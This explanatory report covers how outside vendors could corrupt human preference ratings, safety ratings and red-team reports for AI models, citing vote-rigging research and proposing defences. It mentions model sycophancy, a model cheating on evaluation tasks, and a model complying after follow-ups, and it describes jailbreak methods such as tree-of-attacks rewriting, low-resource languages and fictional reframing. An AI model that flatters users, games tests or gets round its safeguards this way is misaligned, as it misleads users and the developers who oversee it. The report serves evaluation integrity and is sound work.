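# Corrupted human evaluations and red-team reports from outside vendors

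## What do outside vendors tell a developer about a model before release?

Developers of large AI models test each new model before releasing it. In much of this testing, a program marks the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Other questions need people, such as whether readers prefer the model's answers to a competitor's, whether a reply about an overdose goes beyond what the company allows, and whether a patient, hostile user can talk the model into helping with a crime. Developers buy many of these answers from vendors, which are outside firms that they pay for human judgements or testing of a model.

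Vendors sell developers three kinds of evaluation. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In a safety rating, a rater judges whether, or how badly, a response breaks the developer's safety policy. The violation rate is the share of rated responses that break it. In red-teaming, testers deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a model fail. They then write a report of their findings, each of which documents one failure with the evidence needed to reproduce it.

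The people who decide whether to release a model mostly see only the final result of a vendor's work, a percentage or a document. They may compare it with a release threshold, a result they require before the model goes out. A vendor that handed over false results could therefore make a model look better or safer than it is without changing the model. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a vendor doing this to a leading AI model. How much a vendor could achieve this way depends on how developers and vendors divide the work.

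### A blind comparison with Surge

Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, its first large reasoning model, on 2 June 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is useful for following a comparison from start to finish because it names the vendor and describes most of the steps.

The evaluation began with 1,276 tasks, all in English, 30% of them multi-turn conversations. Experts wrote some of the prompts, following a set scheme of everyday uses. The others came from logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, after Microsoft had removed personal information, incomplete requests, adversarial prompts and anything that needed outside tools. The evaluation therefore measured ordinary helpfulness and did not test how the model copes with a hostile user. Microsoft does not say who employed the experts, which matters a little because the people who write the prompts can affect which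 model does best.

Surge, a data-labelling firm, managed the raters. They were native English speakers from general and professional backgrounds who had passed several rounds of qualification in fact-checking, reading comprehension and following instructions. For each prompt, a rater first assessed the two answers separately, marking each as having no, minor or major issues in five areas: instruction following, factuality, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale, which Microsoft coded from −1.5 ("much worse than") to 1.5 ("much better than").

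Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of comparisons, tied 6% and lost 45%. Excluding ties, it won about 52%. Against Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.6, it won 43%, tied 5% and lost 52%. The average preference over Sonnet was 0.07 ± 0.06 on a scale three points wide. Microsoft does not explain the ±, but if it is the usual 95% interval, the lower bound is only 0.01 above zero. The lead over Sonnet came from conciseness, style and tone, which raters preferred in MAI-Thinking-1. The two models were level within the noise on factuality, completeness and instruction following.

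Microsoft publishes too little for a reader to audit the 49%. It gives neither the number of raters nor the number of verdicts per task, and it reports "strong inter-annotator agreement" without a figure. It describes how raters qualified, but not whether anyone later discarded hurried or inconsistent verdicts, by what rule, or whether Surge or Microsoft did so. Vendors commonly filter verdicts this way, and for good reason, since some raters are careless, but developers see less of this step than of any other. The margin was four percentage points, or about fifty tasks if each counted once, so a filter would not have to remove many verdicts to affect the result.

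It is also not entirely clear who designed the test. Microsoft says that it built the comparison "with" Surge. In a promotional article about the same evaluation, Surge says that its general service includes both supplying the raters and designing the blind comparisons. If Surge did both here, it controlled more of the evaluation than the technical report indicates. Neither account suggests that Surge altered a result.

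*Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's launch post, says users "preferred" the new model to Sonnet 4.6, while Microsoft's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, says users rated the two "at parity". With a lead of 49 to 45, either description is just about defensible. The product page also lists a lower score on a mathematics contest (95.9% against 97.0%) and a lower limit on text in one conversation (200,000 tokens, or word fragments, against 256,000), so the page may be based on an earlier version of the model or an earlier round of ratings. Microsoft chose both wordings and does not explain the difference.

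### Ratings against a safety policy

People can prefer an answer that breaks the safety policy. Microsoft trained a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people will score an answer, entirely on preferences from several vendors' annotators. In an audit, the model gave 87.8% of the responses that broke the policy at least three out of five. A developer that wants to know about safety therefore has to ask about it separately from preference.

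When raters check a model's responses for policy violations, the developer does more of the early work than it does for preference ratings, because it writes the policy and usually picks the prompts. The model answers the prompts, raters apply the policy to each response, the vendor reconciles their disagreements, and someone counts the violations. Raters must know a long policy well enough to apply it, and the count depends heavily on where they draw the line between a minor violation and none.

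In the documents that developers publish, however, people now do little of this rating. Microsoft's main safety figures come from models that score each response from 1 to 5, with anything above 3 counting as a pass. OpenAI also labels much of its own safety testing by machine. Outside judgement plays a smaller part. Vendors wrote some of the 2,500 scenarios that Microsoft used to build its test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for two of its 2025 releases, the company asked a panel of outside specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help an expert compared with a novice. To measure how well its automatic monitors catch dangerous requests in GPT-5.6,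 a model family it released in July 2026, OpenAI used examples that subject-matter experts and its own employees had validated.

A vendor therefore seems to have less influence over the published violation rate than over the win rate. It still has some, because an automated judge is only as trustworthy as the human verdicts its makers check it against, and those verdicts may well come from a vendor.

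### Red-team reports

Microsoft ran two red-teaming programmes on MAI-Thinking-1. In the internal one, the company's safety researchers worked alongside external annotators screened for skill at adversarial prompting. Over fifteen engagements, they ran more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 categories of the safety policy. Each scenario lasted five to ten turns, so a tester could keep pushing after the first refusal. The annotators worked from a tracker that set the goal, context and policy category for each scenario. They recorded the outcome, its severity, the turn at which the model first broke the policy and the worst passage of text. These records are the closest Microsoft's report comes to safety ratings by outsiders. The programme was mostly in English and excluded images and the use of software tools.

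For the independent programme, Microsoft used its AI Red Team, another group within the company, and unnamed "third-party vendors". They tested areas where fixed tests are weakest, including automated attacks, misuse of code, mental-health harms and languages other than English. Microsoft describes two results. The model was vulnerable to Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a harmful request, drops the versions that fail and develops the ones that come close. Requests that the model reliably refused in English also got through in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay. Microsoft does not report the number of testers, attempts or failures for this programme, or say which finding came from a vendor.

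Microsoft changed the model in response to both findings. It generated training data aimed at the tree attacks and reports a large drop in their success. It also translated its best English attacks into the weak languages and trained on those, which closed much of the gap. Red-team findings therefore help a developer decide whether to release a model and what to repair first.

Contracts differ, and some steps can sit on either side, but a typical division of labour looks like this.

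| Step | Side-by-side comparison | Safety rating | Red-team report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Developer, sometimes with the vendor's writers | Developer, sometimes with the vendor's writers | Developer sets the scope; testers write the attacks |
| Judging | Vendor's raters | Vendor's raters, under the developer's policy | Testers |
| Quality filtering | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, then the developer if it reproduces findings |
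| Summary | Developer, if it gets the raw verdicts; otherwise vendor | Developer, if it gets the raw verdicts; otherwise vendor | Vendor, unless the developer writes its own |

The last row varies most. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, Google DeepMind let outside testers choose their own methods and collected all their raw data, then had its own experts rate the severity of each harm and write the reports, according to a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. Under that arrangement, a vendor could leave a failure out of the data but could not play one down in the report.

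### What else is on the table when a developer decides

Few published accounts describe a release that relied on a single vendor's findings. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but does not replace it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a fairly full account of both kinds of work.

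Much of the evidence about GPT-5.6 is internal. OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations drawn from real use. It also replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, write the last reply, to forecast how often it would break policy. It used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests. Outside organisations also tested the model. SecureBio covered biology, Irregular covered hacking, METR measured how long a software task the model can finish alone, Apollo Research tested for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covered several of these areas. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI then made its case for the safeguards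 in an internal report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and the company made the final decision.

OpenAI says that, before launch, it dealt with every finding from the four private organisations that tested those safeguards. AISI, which also tested them, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected further work to turn up similar ones even after OpenAI had worked to fix those it reported. AISI's results suggest that the private organisations found only some of the safeguards' faults.

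That second opinion is not always available. For GPT-5.5, the previous model, OpenAI said that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final set-up blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI had been unable to test the final configuration properly, as the news site Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). For that claim, the public had OpenAI's account of results from testers it had engaged, but no independent check of the version people would use.

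Developers sometimes let an outside tester publish its own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI again relied on both internal and external jailbreak testing for its flagship model. The firm Irregular published its own account of the hacking tests, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such publication usually needs the client's consent. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat a tester's work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require OpenAI's approval before any publication.

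Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings and compared them with its own investigations, according to the Future of Life Institute. These checks would probably expose an invented failure, but they would not cover a failure that a tester chose not to report.

How much a result counts also depends on its form. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing whatever they said. OpenAI wrote in May that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers'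 concerns against the favourable metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Those testers were OpenAI's own people and nobody had falsified anything, so the episode is only an analogy. But it does show preference figures outweighing a correct warning that was based on an impression. If other developers weigh evidence the same way, a vendor who can influence a win rate can persuade them more easily than one who can only describe concerns in writing. However, Microsoft names no win rate that would have stopped the release of MAI-Thinking-1, and OpenAI's recent system cards use safety evidence to justify release. Outsiders cannot tell how often a preference figure bought from a vendor decides a release.

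### What counts as a compromised vendor

The outside organisations in these documents do quite different work. Surge is a data vendor that sells the judgements of a large pool of raters, whose individual verdicts mean little until they are combined. Irregular and Gray Swan, which tests models against adversarial attacks, are specialist firms that bring their own methods, and a handful of experts may produce the whole result. METR and SecureBio do similar work as nonprofits. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under agreements with developers, but this report does not count them as vendors.

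A vendor is compromised if its management, its staff or an intruder deliberately alters the results it reports. They can do this at any step the vendor controls, by changing the verdicts, the filter that decides which verdicts are kept, or the draft of the report.

Honest error is different from corruption, even when it does as much damage. A rater who skims two answers and guesses adds noise, but falsifying a verdict means recording a preference for the answer the rater thinks is worse. Measurement can also fail, and a good tester will report that. For example, METR told OpenAI that its own time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust, because the model had cheated on the tasks unusually often and the figure depended on how one counted the cheating.

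Client pressure is harder to distinguish from vendor corruption. A developer can narrow a red team's scope, ask for gentler wording or publish only the favorable parts of a report. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI has the final say over which parts of an outside assessor's report go into its system cards. A developer that misuses these powers can mislead readers, but it knows what it asked for and what it cut, whereas a compromised vendor deceives the developer too. A vendor therefore counts as compromised if it softens its findings unasked and doesn't tell the client, but not if it softens them on the client's instructions.

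## How few falsified judgements change which model people appear to prefer?

Suppose a vendor runs 1,276 side-by-side comparisons between a developer's new model and a rival, the number of tasks in Microsoft's test of MAI-Thinking-1. Each comparison gets one verdict, with no ties. Suppose too that people like the two models equally well, so honest raters split 638 to 638. How many verdicts would a compromised vendor have to change to make the new model look better?

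Flipping one verdict, so that a loss goes into the records as a win, would put the new model ahead by 639 to 637. A sensible developer would ignore that lead, because honest raters often produce one that small by luck. To judge whether a lead is too big for luck, statisticians use

z = (wins − losses) / √n

where n is the number of comparisons. If every verdict were a coin toss, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, and a result outside that range counts as significant at the 5% level. For 1,276 comparisons √n is about 35.7, so the new model needs a lead of just over 70.

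Each flip turns a loss into a win, which widens the lead by two. The vendor therefore needs to flip 36 verdicts, or 2.8% of them. The score becomes 674 to 602, and the developer sees a statistically significant win rate of 52.8% (z = 2.02).

The vendor could also produce a statistically significant lead without falsifying any verdicts. If it discards 69 verdicts that went against the new model (5.4% of the total) as "low quality", 638 wins and 569 losses remain, and z is 1.99. This takes nearly twice as many verdicts as flipping, because each discard widens the lead by one rather than two. Discarding may still be safer for the vendor, because raters sincerely gave every remaining verdict and vendors have honest reasons to throw out careless work.

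Making a slightly worse model win takes more effort. If the new model's true win rate is 48%, or 612 wins to 664 losses, the vendor has to flip 62 verdicts (4.9%) to reach the same 674 to 602. As a rule of thumb,

flips needed ≈ 0.98√n + n(0.5 − p)

where p is the true win rate. The first term is the cost of making a tie look significant, and the second is the cost of closing the real gap. At a true win rate of 40%, the vendor would need more than 160 flips, about 13% of the verdicts, and the fraud would be much harder to hide.

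The formula also shows that a bigger test gives less protection than one might expect. With 10,000 comparisons between equally good models, the vendor must flip about 98 verdicts, which takes more work than in a smaller test but is only 1% of the total. For a model with a true win rate of 48%, the share the vendor must flip falls from 4.9% to about 3%.

Raters could change the result without the vendor's managers being involved. A rater who always votes for the new model would have honestly chosen it about half the time, so flipping 36 judgements takes about 72 such votes. If each rater handles 20 comparisons, four raters would usually be enough.

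These are illustrations, not evidence about whether anyone altered Microsoft's results or any other real evaluation. They also assume that verdicts are independent. In practice, one rater judges many comparisons and several raters may judge the same task, so a careful analyst would allow a wider margin for luck, and the vendor would need to flip more verdicts. Far fewer flips could fool a developer that looks only at which number is bigger.

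### How a ranking is built from pairs

Vendors keep their verdicts private, so researchers have studied manipulation on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for ranking players from their match results.

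The method gives each model a score. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two models have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If A's score is about 0.4 higher, A wins 60% of the time. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Because the program fits all the scores together, a vote can change the score of a model that wasn't part of the comparison. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B and C are level, and nobody has compared A with C. The scores then imply that A would beat C 60% of the time. If someone adds votes for B over C until B wins 55% of those comparisons, the implied chance that A beats C rises to about 65%.

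Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect this to an old problem in elections. Earlier work showed that Bradley–Terry scores in effect follow the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below them on each ballot. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking their favourite's main rival below candidates they like even less, and the same tactic works on a leaderboard.

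### Deleting two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it had changed.

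Deleting two votes (0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes recorded losses by the version that had been second to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley–Terry score because the method assigns them a very low probability. When the researchers showed the two verdicts to a strong AI model, it judged both atypical, so someone who wanted to remove those votes could have given a respectable reason.

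Losing votes at random does much less harm. When the researchers randomly deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the eight other datasets they examined, the leader stayed first in every trial. Careless record-keeping is therefore unlikely to change the winner, but a person who can see all the votes and choose among them may need to tamper with very few.

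The most relevant dataset for a vendor's client is probably MT-Bench, which has six models, 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. Changing the top-ranked model required deleting 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang, Shen and colleagues think the expert raters and better questions probably explain why it took that many. They may be right, but they also found that rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart, and the leader on MT-Bench may simply have had a larger lead.

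Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared deleting votes with flipping and adding them. On MT-Bench, 46 flips had the same effect as 92 deletions, as the two-model arithmetic would suggest. On the Chatbot Arena data, they changed the leader with three flips, five deletions or nine additions. The earlier team needed only two deletions, so these searches do not always find the smallest set, and the true minimum may be lower still.

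A developer can make this harder by counting one model as having overtaken another only if the ranges of uncertainty around their scores no longer overlap. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied this rule, altering the ranking took 13 times as many changes on average. Swapping the second and third models on MT-Bench took 33 flips instead of 7, which is still only about 1% of the votes.

### Voting to promote one model

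Those experiments start from a finished set of votes. Other researchers have studied people who cast dishonest votes while voting is still under way, which is closer to what a bribed rater would do.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes and assumed that some came from people promoting one model. They tested three models, ranked 21st, 36th and 39th. When 10% of the votes were dishonest, the models rose by four, seven and nine places. At 1%, two of them rose by two or three places and the third fell by two. When 10% of the votes were instead careless, cast at random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third kept its rank.

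On the real site, a dishonest voter first has to work out which models wrote the answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained a simple program to do this from the words the models used, with 50 answers per model to each prompt. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most target models more than 95% of the time. They then simulated an attack on a record of 1.7 million votes. It took 696 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Because the site picks models largely at random, the attacker would have had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.

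Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, got round that obstacle by using every comparison, including those without the target model. With 20,000 new votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, an attacker who voted dishonestly only when the target appeared raised it by about four places, while one who chose every vote to help the target raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared, it gained five or six places. They report that a few hundred votes can be enough for some improvement.

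Fleisig and colleagues showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking with a simple rule, which is to vote for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. They added as many as 10,000 dishonest votes to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, and 21 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A slower method that recalculates the ranking before each vote raised models by up to 20 places. Rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes.

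They also varied the size of the dataset, from a quarter of the original to twice as large, and found that the number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion. This fits the second term of the formula above, since closing a real gap takes more dishonest votes when there are more honest ones. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so moving a model there should take far more dishonest votes than in these experiments. A vendor's test with about a thousand comparisons is too small to be protected in this way.

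### Honest votes on the wrong prompts

A vendor that helps to choose the prompts may not need any dishonest votes. Suppose raters prefer the new model's answers 60% of the time for creative writing and 45% of the time for everything else. If writing makes up 20% of what the developer's customers ask for, the model's win rate across their requests is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%

If the vendor makes writing 60% of the test, the result is

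0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%

A 54% win rate over 1,276 comparisons gives a z-score of about 2.9. The developer would conclude that people prefer the new model, even though the developer's customers would slightly prefer the rival. Having other raters judge the same items would lead to the same mistake, because every rater answered sincerely.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the Chatbot Arena data by adding real comparisons, with their outcomes unchanged, in whichever language suited the target model best. One model rose from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian, and another from 38th to 23rd with extra prompts in Croatian. Some models moved with only 500 extra prompts. A client would probably notice many Hungarian prompts in an English-language test, but other groupings are harder to spot. When the researchers chose prompts by whether they called for creativity, mathematics,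 specialist knowledge or complex reasoning, they still moved models by up to 14 places.

The researchers also changed which models took part. If the target usually beats a third model, and that model usually beats the target's main rival, adding copies of the third model gives the target more wins and the rival more losses. With ten copies, one model rose from 19th to 4th, though most gained between one and seven places. When they combined added copies with favourable prompts, the largest rise was 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

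Removing a model can also change how the others rank. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted all the votes on the most influential model in each dataset. On the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten positions. On MT-Bench, which has six models, none did.

### What carries over to a private vendor

A vendor running a private test has several advantages over someone voting on a public website. If it runs the blinding, it knows which model wrote each answer. Every comparison can involve the client's model, so the vendor doesn't have to go through 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 votes. It may also choose the raters, some of the prompts and the rules for discarding verdicts. An outside voter can't delete other people's votes, but a vendor can wait until all the verdicts are in and then calculate exactly which ones to remove, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did.

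A developer could remove the models' names before sending answers to the vendor. That would help, but perhaps not for long. The rival is usually a model anyone can use, so a vendor could send it the same prompts, learn to recognise its style and assume that the other answer came from the client. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimated that their program for recognising models cost about $440 to build.

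In other respects a private test is harder to corrupt than a public leaderboard, where no client supervises the voters. A test of two models has no votes on other models to exploit and no place for copies of a third. The developer normally decides which rivals to include. Most importantly, the developer can ask for the records, see who gave each verdict and when, and count how many verdicts the vendor discarded from each side.

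However, falsified judgements may be hard to detect from individual verdicts. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer-science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen, had clear guidelines and had no time limit, yet their agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If conscientious raters disagree that much, a client can't tell whether an odd verdict is dishonest, a mistake or a matter of taste. False verdicts would be easier to spot with more factual prompts.

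The number of flips needed depends most on the true gap in popularity between the models. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that rankings were easier to overturn when the scores were close, and Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of slightly higher-scoring ones tended to be easier to move. In a two-model test, a vendor would struggle to make a clearly worse model win, since a true win rate of 40% already requires more than 160 flips. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer compares two checkpoints (saved versions of the same model) or tests a new model against a close competitor. If the two options are equally popular, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to popularity, but it could matter a good deal if they differ in something the raters were not judging, such as safety.

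None of the researchers studied a vendor, and almost all of them worked with copies of old votes. Zhao and colleagues did get 100 automated queries past Chatbot Arena's bot checks in October 2024, but they recorded only ties to avoid affecting the ranking. In early 2025, the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate it. The experiments estimate how many false votes could change a ranking, but not how often anyone tries to change one.

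### Defences and how well they worked

Several of the same researchers tested ways to stop the attacks.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Abstaining unless the target model appears | Removed about 80% of the gain (Min and colleagues) |
| Discard votes that contradict the expected winner | Choosing every vote to help the target | Strictest filter left a gain of 6 or 7 places, against 9 or 10 with the loosest (Min and colleagues) |
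| Compare each user's votes with normal voting | Voting at random when the target is absent | Caught these users, but not those who copied the public ranking (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues) |
| Publish slightly altered scores | Copying the public ranking | Caught more attackers as the alterations grew, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues) |
| Give more weight to wins by strong models | Adding copies of a helpful model | Cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, while the average stayed near 3 (Fleisig and colleagues) |

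Attackers can adapt to some of these defenses. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20% of their votes normally could cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain.

Other measures make an attack expensive. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues recommend logins, limits on each account and a ban on reusing prompts. They estimate that the ban would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, because each new prompt needs its own recognition program. At that rate, the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-placed model to first would cost about $450,000.

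Most of these defences are little use against a vendor, which already has the accounts, the raters and the answers. Discarding unexpected votes could even help a dishonest vendor by giving it an official reason to remove inconvenient ones. A developer could limit that risk by setting the rule for discarding votes before the test begins and applying it without knowing which model each vote favoured.

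Two of the researchers' ideas transfer better. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that nobody can win by flooding the test with one kind of prompt. They did not measure how well this works against skewed prompts. In the writing example, equal weights would give 52.5%, still on the wrong side of 50%. A developer can choose better weights than a public leaderboard can, because it knows what its customers ask for. Weighting writing at 20% and everything else at 80% brings the result back to 48%.

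A developer can also measure how fragile a result is before relying on it, as Huang, Shen and colleagues urge. Their program checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. It requires the individual verdicts, so a developer that receives only a percentage from its vendor cannot run it. It also cannot restore verdicts that the vendor has already removed, or distinguish a weaker model's genuine win from a falsified one. But if removing a dozen verdicts erases a model's win, the developer knows which ones to check first.

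## How can safety ratings make a model look safer than it is?

Suppose a vendor's raters check 2,000 of a new model's responses against the developer's safety policy, and 20 of the responses actually violate it, a rate of 1%. To release the model, the developer requires a rate below 0.5%, or fewer than ten violations, so the model fails if the raters are honest and accurate.

A compromised vendor relabels 11 of the 20 violations as safe. The developer now sees nine violations, a rate of 0.45%, and the model passes. The vendor changed 0.55% of the labels, whereas in the earlier example of two equally popular models, the vendor had to flip 2.8% of the verdicts to give one of them a significant lead.

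Safety ratings are this fragile because failures are rare, so the result depends on a small number of labels. A bigger test hardly changes the share that the vendor must falsify. With 20,000 responses and 200 violations, it would have to relabel 101, still about 0.5% of the responses. Chance rarely produces the same effect. An honest test of 2,000 responses from this model would find nine or fewer violations only about once in 200 tries.

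The falsification would barely change the percentage of labels that are right, which is the usual measure of rating quality. The falsified labels are right for 99.45% of the responses, and a rater who marked everything safe without reading it would be right for 99%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly notes that when most answers are correct, an AI model grading other models' answers can look accurate by accepting nearly all of them, even if it is poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

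### Correcting for missed violations

Statisticians would describe the fraud as a fall in sensitivity, the share of real violations that the raters mark as violations. Here it drops from 100% to 45%, or nine out of 20. If the raters never mark a safe response as unsafe, a developer that knows their sensitivity can work out the true rate:

true rate = observed rate / sensitivity

In the example, 0.45% divided by 0.45 gives 1%, and the model fails as it should.

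The correction is useless if the vendor also supplies the sensitivity. If the vendor claims that its raters catch 95% of violations, the corrected rate is 0.47% and the model still passes, as it would with any claim above 90%. The vendor may not have to invent a number. Suppose its raters flagged all 20 violations and a manager overruled them on 11. If the vendor then measures sensitivity against its own final labels, those 11 responses count as safe, and the raters appear to have caught all nine violations.

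Real raters also flag some safe responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that allows for this. Applied to violations, it is

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that raters mark as unsafe. When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate matters a lot. If raters wrongly flag 1% of the safe responses in the example, they produce about 20 false alarms alongside the 20 real violations. The vendor then has a perfectly good reason to review all 40 flags, and it can hide 11 dishonest reversals among 20 honest ones.

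### What a clean record proves

Sometimes raters report no violations at all. If the true rate is v, the chance of finding none in n independent responses is (1 − v)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵛ when v is small. That chance falls to 5% when n times v is about 3, so

upper 95% bound ≈ 3/n

If raters find no violations in n responses, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. For example, 2,000 responses without a violation are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a model that received a million similar requests a day would break the policy about 1,500 times a day. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.5%, a developer needs about 600 responses without a violation.

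The rule assumes that raters catch every violation. If they catch only 45%, the bound for 2,000 responses rises to 0.33%. If the vendor deletes all the violations, the bound is meaningless.

A developer could make the fraud somewhat harder by applying its threshold to the upper bound instead of the observed rate. The bound would stay below 0.5% only if the raters reported at most four violations in 2,000 responses, so the vendor would have to relabel 16 responses, which is still only 0.8% of the labels.

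### Prompts that are easy to refuse

A vendor that writes the prompts can lower the violation rate without falsifying any labels. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) studied AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models. Many of the requests contain phrases that make their purpose obvious, such as "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught", which a real criminal would have good reason to avoid.

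Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests. It kept the harmful purpose and the details, but replaced the alarming words with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world. They then gave both versions to ten models and had GPT-5.1 judge the responses. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the response was unsafe and would be useful in the real world. They repeated the test on StrongREJECT, a collection they had not used when designing the method.

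| Collection | Requests tested | Success rate, original wording | Success rate, rewritten once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

GPT-4o complied with none of the 207 original AdvBench requests but with 81% of the rewritten ones. By the rule of three, the first result means its true compliance rate should be no more than about 1.4%, but only on prompts like the original ones. The meaning of a clean record therefore depends on which prompts the test's writer chose.

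These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The rewriting also changed the setting, and presenting a request as fiction is a well-known way to jailbreak a model. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the results. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling firm with a commercial interest in better test data. Still, the gap is large enough that a vendor could probably make many models look safe just by phrasing its prompts bluntly.

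Near-identical requests make a test look more thorough than it is, because a model that refuses one request to write a guide to identity theft will probably refuse five similar ones. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were almost identical to another one, and Golchin and Wetter had only 207 left after removing the repeats.

A vendor with access to the model could also try its prompts in advance and leave out those that draw harmful responses, which might not be many. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had an AI judge label the responses. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models. All seven would have had a perfect record on the other 5,491, although more than 2,600 of those were labeled malicious. A vendor testing only the safest model,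 which responded harmfully about 1.5% of the time, could have given it a perfect record by dropping about 90 prompts.

A vendor that sends only single prompts would also miss harmful answers that come later in a conversation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has warned that a model may refuse a harmful request and then provide the information after several follow-up questions.

### Grades, disputes and totals

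Many safety ratings are grades on a scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which level 3 and above count as harmful. At level 2, the model seems to engage with a harmful request but steers away from it or leaves the information incomplete. At level 3, it gives some relevant information with significant caveats. A vendor can remove a level 3 violation by lowering its grade one step, and it could defend many of those changes. If the developer's threshold counts only severe violations, the vendor can leave a violation in the records and rate it as less severe.

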